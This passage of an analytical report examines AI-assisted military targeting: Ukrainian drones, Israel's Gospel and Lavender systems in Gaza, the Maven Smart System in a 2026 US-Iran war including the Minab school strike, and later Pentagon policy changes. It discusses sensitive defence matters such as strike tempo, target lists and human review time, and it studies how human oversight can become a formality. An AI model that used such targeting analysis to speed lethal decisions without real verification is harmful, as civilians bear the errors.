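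Distance is adding to the pressure for more autonomy. Since late 2025, Ukraine has made large-scale use of strike drones that have ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. A continuous radio link is harder to keep over such distances. The Fourth Law plans a drone whose pilot would only set a point on a map. The drone would then fly there, drop a bomb and return in radio silence. If the software also chose what to bomb, the pilot would be choosing an area instead of a target. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that people should keep making the decisions to attack. Without a link, they have to make those decisions before launch, when the pilot knows least about what the drone will find.

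### Interceptors and mass attacks

Ukraine struggles to defend against Russia's long-range drones because there are so many of them. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Shahed at about $35,000 and reports that fewer than 10% hit their targets. Russia can afford such a low hit rate because the drones are cheap and the defenders have to deal with all of them.

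A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 50 metres a second. If defenders detect it 90 kilometres away, they have half an hour, which is plenty of time for a person to decide. But they are short of affordable weapons and crews. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, so Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that cost a few thousand dollars and destroy a Shahed by ramming it or exploding beside it.

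Suppose 120 Shaheds cross a region in an hour and each attempt at interception occupies a pilot for ten minutes.

| Arrangement | Shaheds destroyed per pilot | Pilots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, 50% success | 3 | 40 |
| Automatic guidance at the end, 80% success | 4.8 | 25 |
| The same, with three interceptors per pilot | 14.4 | 9 |

The figures are invented, but they show why a force under mass attack would want both guidance and a higher fan-out. Reduced human control carries fairly little risk here, because a Shahed has nobody on board and a wasted interceptor costs little. The remaining danger is that an interceptor hits a friendly aircraft, as Patriot missiles did in 2003.

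An FPV drone first seen 300 metres away and flying at 25 metres a second arrives in 12 seconds, too little time for a soldier to notice it, launch an interceptor by hand and steer it. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at anything approaching.

### The Gospel and Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. In the bombing of Gaza that followed, Israel used two of its programs, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender. The Gospel combines intelligence sources to suggest buildings and other objects that may have military uses, while Lavender focuses on people. Both are decision-support systems and do not fire weapons.

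Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, made the best-known on-the-record claim about their output. In an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, he said that Israel used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is 730 times the old rate. But the war lasted only 11 days, and Kochavi was describing a unit with hundreds of staff as well as software. His comparison also doesn't show that the new targets were as important or as well researched as the old ones.

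The number of targets struck grew much less. These figures also come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which drew on military statements and other sources:

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

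The daily rate was two to four times that of earlier campaigns. Intelligence sources told the magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck only 100 to 200 targets a day and still ran out of worthwhile ones.

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from anonymous Israeli soldiers and officials. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six intelligence officers, who said that the program learned the characteristics of known militants, looked for those characteristics in the rest of the population, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The army then chose a score above which a person counted as a suspected militant. At its peak, the list of suspects had 37,000 names.

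According to the same officers, the army approved general use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correctly linked to Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the other 33,300 would exceed Israel's reported estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every fighter in both groups. It seems more likely that the accuracy was lower when the list was longest or that "militant" was defined loosely. One officer said the army lowered the required score on days when it ran short of targets, and that the list then included police and civil-defence workers. The 90% result is weak evidence of the list's accuracy at thresholds lower than the one used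 for the sample.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. IDF spokespeople told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" and that the military used no AI system to predict whether someone was a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described ranking people by their similarity to known militants. He added that people made the final decisions.

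The IDF (2024) described the approval process in a fuller statement, last updated in October 2026. An analyst must independently examine the intelligence behind any suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. The rules forbid treating a listing in Lavender as sufficient.

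Both accounts may be partly true, because one mostly describes rules and the other mostly describes practice. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas, while three officers said that in others a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Washington Post reported that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, and that the army had cut the requirement for supporting a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human intelligence to one. Its sources said soldiers sometimes skipped this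 requirement.

### What was missing from a 20-second review

The 20-second figure comes from one senior officer, whom Abraham calls B. He said he spent about that long on each suspected junior militant, reviewed dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error. B. thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Bombing still depended on a separate check of expected civilian deaths.

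Twenty seconds is clearly too short to examine a person's file, but the shortage of time was largely a choice. Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes, a small part of a working day. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If 100 were on duty at any time and only ten of them reviewed targets, the formula for review time gives:

> 10 reviewers × 86,400 seconds ÷ 429 targets struck per day ≈ 2,014 seconds, or 34 minutes each

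Even if they had to examine ten candidates for every target struck, they would have had more than three minutes for each. This estimate is rough, since other units also found targets and the work wasn't evenly spread. But the threat didn't require a 20-second check. The army could have verified a man's identity days before he came home, whereas a ship's crew can't examine a missile before someone fires it.

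One intelligence source defended the short reviews, saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant. Israeli leaders also feared further attacks in the first days. That fear was a reason to act quickly against armed groups near the border, but a much weaker reason to hurry to bomb a low-ranking fighter at home with his family.

More time wouldn't have helped the reviewer much without better information. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice can't detect that error, however long the reviewer listens. The officers said they didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. The Washington Post reports that analysts could open the underlying data, but that senior commanders weren't told whether a recommendation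 came from an algorithm or a person. Like Patriot's crews, those commanders could do little to spot an error in the analysis.

Information about bystanders was also poor. Kingsley reports that officers often used phone activity across the surrounding neighbourhood to estimate how many people were in a building. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that power cuts and damage to the phone network made such estimates less reliable, because people whose phones were dead could appear to have left.

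Reviewers had some power to refuse targets, since B. could reject a woman, but they had little reason to use it, because a reviewer who spent an hour clearing an innocent man would have fallen behind. Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, and B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Five officers told the New York Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day.

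The reviewers' most immediate problem was a lack of information, because the check B. described couldn't have caught the most common mistake. They also had too little time, because reading a file takes longer than 20 seconds. Both problems resulted from a policy that rewarded officers for the number of targets they produced. If the testimony is accurate, these reviews put a person in the loop without giving that person meaningful control.

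### Did the software set the pace?

Commanders chose a high tempo before Lavender came into general use. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The reporters checked military orders with officers who knew them, so the account does not rest only on anonymous recollection. According to a +972 report relayed in Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told ministers two days later that the military had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000.

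The strike figures support this order of events. Israel hit 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day. Over the next 30 days, which include the period when Lavender was in general use, it averaged about 410 a day. Israel also fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months. The military still had the software during those eight months, but it had begun to save ammunition and tighten some of its rules.

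Software still mattered because the military needed targets. Eleven officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force got through much of its list of vetted targets within days. The Washington Post's sources said the Gospel then refilled the list, which let the campaign continue without interruption. The Gospel had been in use since 2021 and had probably helped to fill the original list too. The military also decided to pursue tens of thousands of junior fighters individually, which would have been very hard to do by hand.

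Without the software, Israel might have bombed less, or with less regard for what it was hitting. About half of the targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings that the military called "power targets", and it didn't need a program that scores people to find high-rises. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it, and blames human choices for the failures. It also warns that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The evidence fits the view that commanders chose the pace of the bombing and the software helped them sustain it.

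In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) adds that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. This is a harsh reading, and the IDF maintains that it assessed each strike individually. But if officers did approve names in 20 seconds, the decisions that mattered most affected thousands of people at once: the score at which someone became a target, how many civilians an officer could risk and how much corroboration was required. Senior commanders didn't make all of these decisions. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

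## 2026: AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps had tried out in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Unlike in Gaza, very little testimony has emerged from the people who reviewed targets, so the debate about human control relies mostly on strike counts and on one strike that killed more than 100 children.

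### From sensor to strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone video. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes how analysts had been searching frame by frame for things that might appear for only a moment. CSIS cites a commercial example from 2022, when the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up (85 × 365), so most of the images will go unseen unless software reviews them first.

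The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built, now covers most of the targeting cycle.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the data | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and reports on one map | Moves between sources on the same screen |
| Label objects | Draws a yellow box around each possible target | Confirms or rejects the label |
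| Match a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons, using time to strike, distance and fuel | Selects the target and compares the options |
| Pass on the order | Carries the order from the same screen | Orders the strike |
| Track the result | Shows images of the target and helps assess the damage | Judges whether the strike worked |

Maven is a decision-support system with a person in the loop. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to need eight or nine systems for this work and moved detections between them by hand.

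Putting everything on one screen saves a lot of time, but it may remove some chances to notice a mistake. An analyst who copies a location from an intelligence database into a strike plan might wonder how old the entry is, but on a shared map the same entry is one symbol among hundreds. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can check the labels, but it doesn't cite any measurement of how well they check them.

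Palantir added language models to Maven in late 2024 by connecting it to Anthropic's Claude. (The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on how it may use Claude.) Staff can now question Maven in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said the models can also find patterns in thousands of detections over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

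The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. This distinction matters less than it might seem. If a model ranks 3,000 known sites and an officer works through the top 200, the ranking strongly influences which sites the force attacks, even though all of them were already in a database.

### The tempo and the claimed gains

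The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. The average without the first day is about 324, roughly a third of the first day's count. Pigman cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which is consistent with the White House total.

AI's contribution to this pace is hard to determine. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) cites Craig Jones, an academic who studies military lawyers, as saying that the opening attack would have been impossible, or almost impossible, to carry out in the same way without AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the rate of precision strikes unprecedented in modern US history. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it gives no source and doesn't state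 the earlier limit.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a reason to doubt the tenfold figure. According to the US Air Force's summary of that campaign, about 19,900 aim points were hit in 30 days, or more than 650 a day. The comparison is imperfect, because one target can have several aim points and many of the strikes supported troops on the ground. But it suggests that the supply of aircraft and missiles limits the number of strikes at least as much as the speed of targeting does.

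CSIS also cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The agency was responsible for producing Maven's computer-vision models, so its officials aren't neutral judges.

The official probably meant that the two gains apply only to the steps that the software performs. If they multiplied and applied to the whole targeting cycle, a process that once took ten hours would now take 12 minutes, which is too short for even half an hour of human checking. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), found that Maven had cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. A gain of that size is plausible for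 one step, and commanders can still decide how much time to spend on the checks that follow.

Pentagon staff's use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the war, according to Pentagon figures reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, this is about 15 billion words, which would take a person a million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of this text was presumably documents fed into the models rather than their output. Staff can't have read more than a tiny fraction of those documents, so they had to rely on the models' selections and summaries.

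### How long could anyone look?

Central Command hasn't disclosed how many people reviewed targets. If 20 reviewers were on duty at all times and did nothing else, the formula for review time gives:

> 20 reviewers × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 1,728 seconds, or about 29 minutes each

Keeping 20 posts filled around the clock takes at least 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The result changes in proportion to the assumed number of reviewers:

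| Reviewers always on duty | First day, 1,000 targets | Average day, 342 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

These figures are in person-minutes, so if an analyst, an intelligence officer and a lawyer each examine the target, they have to share them. With 20 reviewers on the first day, there would be 29 person-minutes per target, or less than ten minutes for each of the three. Reviewers also need time for the candidates they reject. If they examine five candidates for every one that the force strikes, they have about six person-minutes for each candidate.

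Preparing targets before the war would leave reviewers more time for new ones. A researcher told Brumfiel (2026) that there were thousands of targets across Iran and that teams in the United States and Israel would be responsible for tracking and updating them. No public count shows how many of the first day's 1,000 targets came from such lists. If 900 did, and each needed only a five-minute confirmation on the day, the same 20 reviewers would have had about four hours for each of the 100 new targets.

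But the average would also be 29 minutes if reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each of 900 targets and nearly five hours on each of the other 100. The strike count is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the reviews were careful or cursory. It would be more useful to know how many recommended targets the reviewers rejected, what evidence they opened and when someone had last checked each site.

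The date of the last check matters because prepared targets go out of date. Reviewing them in peacetime is a good way to deal with the shortage of time in war, but only if someone keeps the list current. If a force has 3,000 sites on file and 1% of them change from military to civilian use each year, about 150 entries will be wrong after five years without updates. Spending an hour a year checking recent images and public information for each site would take about two full-time analysts, a small expense compared with almost anything else in an air campaign.

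### The school at Minab

At about 11:16 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A second missile hit less than a minute later, according to a teacher quoted by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor revised an earlier figure of 168 dead to 156.

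The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Brumfiel reports that satellite images show a wall separating the school from the base between 2013 and 2016. In 2026, US military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Middle East Eye (2026) relays a New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may be why nobody had updated the entry.

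Anyone who compared the entry with recent satellite images could have noticed the wall and caught the mistake. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* pointed out that the school also had a website and years of activity online. Bloomberg found that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

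Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. RUSI also blames people for failing to keep the data current, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing the strike. Sources who had taken part in the internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much.

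On this evidence, AI didn't create the false label, and planners working by hand could have made the same mistake. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners relied on outdated maps. But Maven may have made the old label more convincing. An officer who sees both a database entry and a recommendation from Maven may think that two sources agree, even if the recommendation is based on the entry. If two sources each mislabel 5% of sites, both will be wrong about 0.25% of sites if they are independent, but 5% if one copies the other.

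It is still unclear whether officers would have chosen the site without Maven's recommendation. The public evidence that Maven recommended it comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon has been slow to settle the matter. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related review was delayed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by late November. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, had told Congress only that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.

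In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. US officials hadn't answered the mission's requests for information. The mission also concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military objective.

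What is feasible depends partly on the time available. The United States chose when to start this war, and the school had been separate from the base for about a decade. Twenty people could have spent 15 minutes checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets in less than 13 hours. Even if a chance to kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, determined the hour of the attack, planners could have checked the buildings in the preceding weeks. The military could have removed the school from the list and probably had enough time to find the error, but it acted on wrong information that nobody had checked.

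### Approval and verification

On 16 September, the day before the UN mission published its findings, witnesses critical of AI-assisted targeting told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The criticism depends on the difference between approving a target and verifying it. An officer can approve a target just by agreeing with a recommendation, but verifying it means checking the recommendation against evidence it wasn't based on. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality".

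The Pentagon usually replies to such criticism that people make the decisions. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, Stanley said that "you always have the human who will analyze the situation". Officials also stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. These claims may well be true, and they matter for deciding who is responsible. But they don't answer the critics, because someone can make a decision without verifying the information behind it.

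The speed that critics emphasize doesn't fully explain Minab either, since planners had years to correct the database entry. Speed is a more likely cause of error when Maven proposes a new target during the fighting and reviewers have only minutes or hours to examine it. Requiring a minimum time for each approval might therefore help with new targets, but it would do little for an old one if the reviewer spent that time looking at the same database entry.

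Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, puts less weight on who makes the decision. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up these errors if it only copies what staff already do. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody assesses the results afterwards, so the force can't tell whether its tools are helping.

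Jones fears that AI will increase errors by orders of magnitude. More strikes alone would increase errors only in proportion to the number of strikes. If one target in 1,000 is wrong, a force that strikes 1,300 targets makes about one mistake, and a force that strikes 13,000 makes about 13. Errors would grow faster than strikes only if the error rate also rose. This could happen if reviewers have less time or trust the software more, but without published assessments of the strikes, nobody outside the military can tell whether the error rate rose.

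Since Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before strikes.

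These changes use the software's speed to support verification. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian, and the software flags 4 of them along with 46 valid targets. Twenty reviewers could divide up the 50 flagged sites, spend two hours on each, and finish in five hours. The civilian site the software missed might be in more danger than before, because reviewers could take the absence of a flag as clearance. Maven also can't correct the military's official databases by itself, so an error can remain there until a person fixes it.

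Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces can't keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign oversight and agree which judgements should stay with people. One way to divide these judgements is the British practice of having a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. Checking a building's use faster helps the legal adviser but does much less for the policy adviser, because a lawful strike can still turn an ally or a local population against the force that carried it out.

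### What faster striking achieved

The campaign did a great deal of damage quickly. Khamenei died on the first day. Over 38 days, according to the White House figures in Klare's article, US forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Military officials argue that the pace kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. A rough formula shows how this could work:

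> sites out of action at one time ≈ sites hit per day × days needed to repair each one

If Iran needed an average of 30 days to repair a site, hitting 342 a day would keep about 10,000 out of action, compared with about 1,000 at a tenth of that rate. This is probably the best argument for high throughput in an air war, but most of the sites Iran can repair would be working again a month after the strikes stopped.

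A high rate of strikes also uses up the worthwhile targets. Axios's sources, cited by O'Connor, said that by July Cooper had told officials in Washington that the target list in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Faster targeting would only have exhausted it sooner. In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Khamenei's son led the country, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

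A slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles to fire at American bases, so the lack of a victory doesn't prove that speed was useless. No public evidence separates Maven's contribution from that of the aircraft, the missiles and years of intelligence work. Pigman reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

Speed probably helped most in the first hours, when Iran's leaders and mobile launchers were most likely to be where planners expected them. It mattered much less for factories and other buildings, which couldn't move. Planners could have delayed many of those strikes by a day to recheck the targets, with little military disadvantage.

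## 2026: Governments rewrite the rules

Seven weeks before the Iran war began, the Pentagon's leaders had decided the department was adopting AI too slowly. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy arguing that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), he also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

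Hegseth was mostly talking about how fast the Pentagon buys and installs software, which takes months, whereas the time-budget test is about seconds. A force could install a new tool within a month and use the time the tool saves to check targets more carefully.

Quick adoption can reduce mistakes. Suppose a force examines 1,000 targets a month with a tool that mislabels 2% of them, and a new tool would mislabel 1%. Testing the new tool for six months before switching leads to 60 more mistakes than switching immediately. But the new tool might have a hidden fault that raises its error rate to 5%. If the force notices after two months and switches back, it has made 60 more mistakes than it would have with the old tool, so switching immediately reduces expected mistakes if the chance of such a fault is below a half. If nobody assesses the results and the fault lasts all six months, the force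 makes 180 more mistakes, and the chance has to be below a quarter. The case for moving fast is therefore much stronger for a force that measures its errors.

### Anthropic's refusal

The new policy conflicted with the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, whose Claude models work inside Maven. The contract ruled out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon proposed removing these limits, and Anthropic refused.

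Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each limit. He said current models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without people, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. He worried about the scale of surveillance, since AI can assemble scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Here force multiplication is an argument against using AI. If compiling one person's file takes an analyst a day, most people are protected because there are too few analysts, and AI could remove that protection.

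The Pentagon held that the government should decide how to use its tools within the law. A Defense Department official later said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The military also has a practical reason to object to a supplier's limits, because officers can't plan an operation around a tool that the company might withdraw partway through.

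A supplier has some reason to limit how a military uses its model, although it would be strange for it to decide which lawful attacks a country may carry out. "Lawful" is a fairly weak limit when US policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the company that trained a model may know more about its failures than the customer does. The limit on weapons also had little effect on the Pentagon's missile defence, where the need for machine speed is clearest, because Phalanx and Patriot use specialised software rather than a language model.

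In February and March, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic. It blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and in June The Next Web described the feud as ongoing.

### The April targeting doctrine

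In April the Pentagon approved a new version of Joint Targeting, the doctrine that guides how its staff find and attack targets, but didn't publish it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on internal documents about the change. Under the earlier rules, a person starts each action, while under the new version AI would start some steps with a person supervising.

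A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets autonomously and that military leaders still decide on the use of force. People would therefore remain in the loop for the strike but might only be on the loop for some of the steps before it.

Under the old arrangement, an analyst looking for a mobile missile launcher notices a suspicious shape, asks for another image, checks the location against other intelligence and then asks the software to suggest a weapon. The software might now do all of this before anyone has looked. If each of the four steps takes one minute of computing and four minutes of waiting for someone to start it, removing the waits cuts preparation time from 20 minutes to 4. That could decide whether a strike is possible on a launcher that drives away after 15 minutes.

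A larger number of candidates may leave less time to approve each one, even though none of that saving has to come from approval time. When people start each search, their working speed limits how many candidates reach the officers who approve strikes. If analysts start 12 searches an hour and two officers review the results, each candidate gets ten person-minutes of review, compared with one if software starts 120 searches an hour.

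When software can start a search without an analyst, the search continues unless a supervisor stops it, so doing nothing no longer prevents it. The officer may then see what looks like a finished case even though nobody has questioned the first step. The risk depends on which steps the software may start. Requesting another satellite image does little harm, but adding a building to a strike list could do a great deal.

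The Pentagon approved the new doctrine within weeks of the start of the Iran war, but the war probably wasn't the main reason for it. A Joint Chiefs of Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from various operations.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told the department to review it every year. Trump complained that previous administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, while competitors were using it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some senior defence leaders have similarly argued that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

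Trump required the Pentagon's AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. That describes a person on the loop. The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't oblige anyone to examine the first target before the weapon fires. A weapon that fires at the wrong vehicle could meet this definition if its operator notices and stops it before the next shot.

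The memorandum also supported the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or disable or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

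Requiring approval for software changes protects soldiers from a tool that suddenly behaves differently, but can also delay repairs. The Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 was still waiting for a software fix when it failed to intercept a Scud missile. A fast approval process for urgent fixes would reduce this risk.

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text by early December. It may have issued one internally, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The latest public version is from January 2023.

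CSIS points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly reviews should help it keep up with AI, but they may make planning harder for developers. If a weapon takes four years to build, the rules would be reviewed about four times before it was ready.

The current Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop, but the official who spoke to NOTUS claimed that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had been responsible for the policy, had tried to correct this misconception a year earlier. He observed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and world leaders often cite a US requirement that doesn't exist. The confusion affects the debate over the revision, because anyone who believes the official's description will see little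 need for Congress to add a safeguard.

### Senator Gallego's objection

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision, concentrating on American military interests (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an accident could lead allies to deny the United States access to their bases and airspace. An enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

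Speed can also be an argument against looser rules. Suppose a host country closes a base 500 kilometres from the fighting after an autonomous weapon kills some of its citizens, and the next available base is 2,000 kilometres away. A jet flying at 900 kilometres an hour would then take about 133 minutes to arrive instead of 33, and saving a few minutes in the targeting cycle wouldn't make up for the delay.

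Gallego didn't cite a case in which this had happened, and allies may well tolerate accidents when they feel threatened themselves. Still, the Pentagon ought to be able to say whether it has looked into the risk. Gallego asked for any assessment it had made, in one of six questions due for answer by 26 June. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, had its own staff for analysing and preventing civilian harm.

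### Congress's competing drafts

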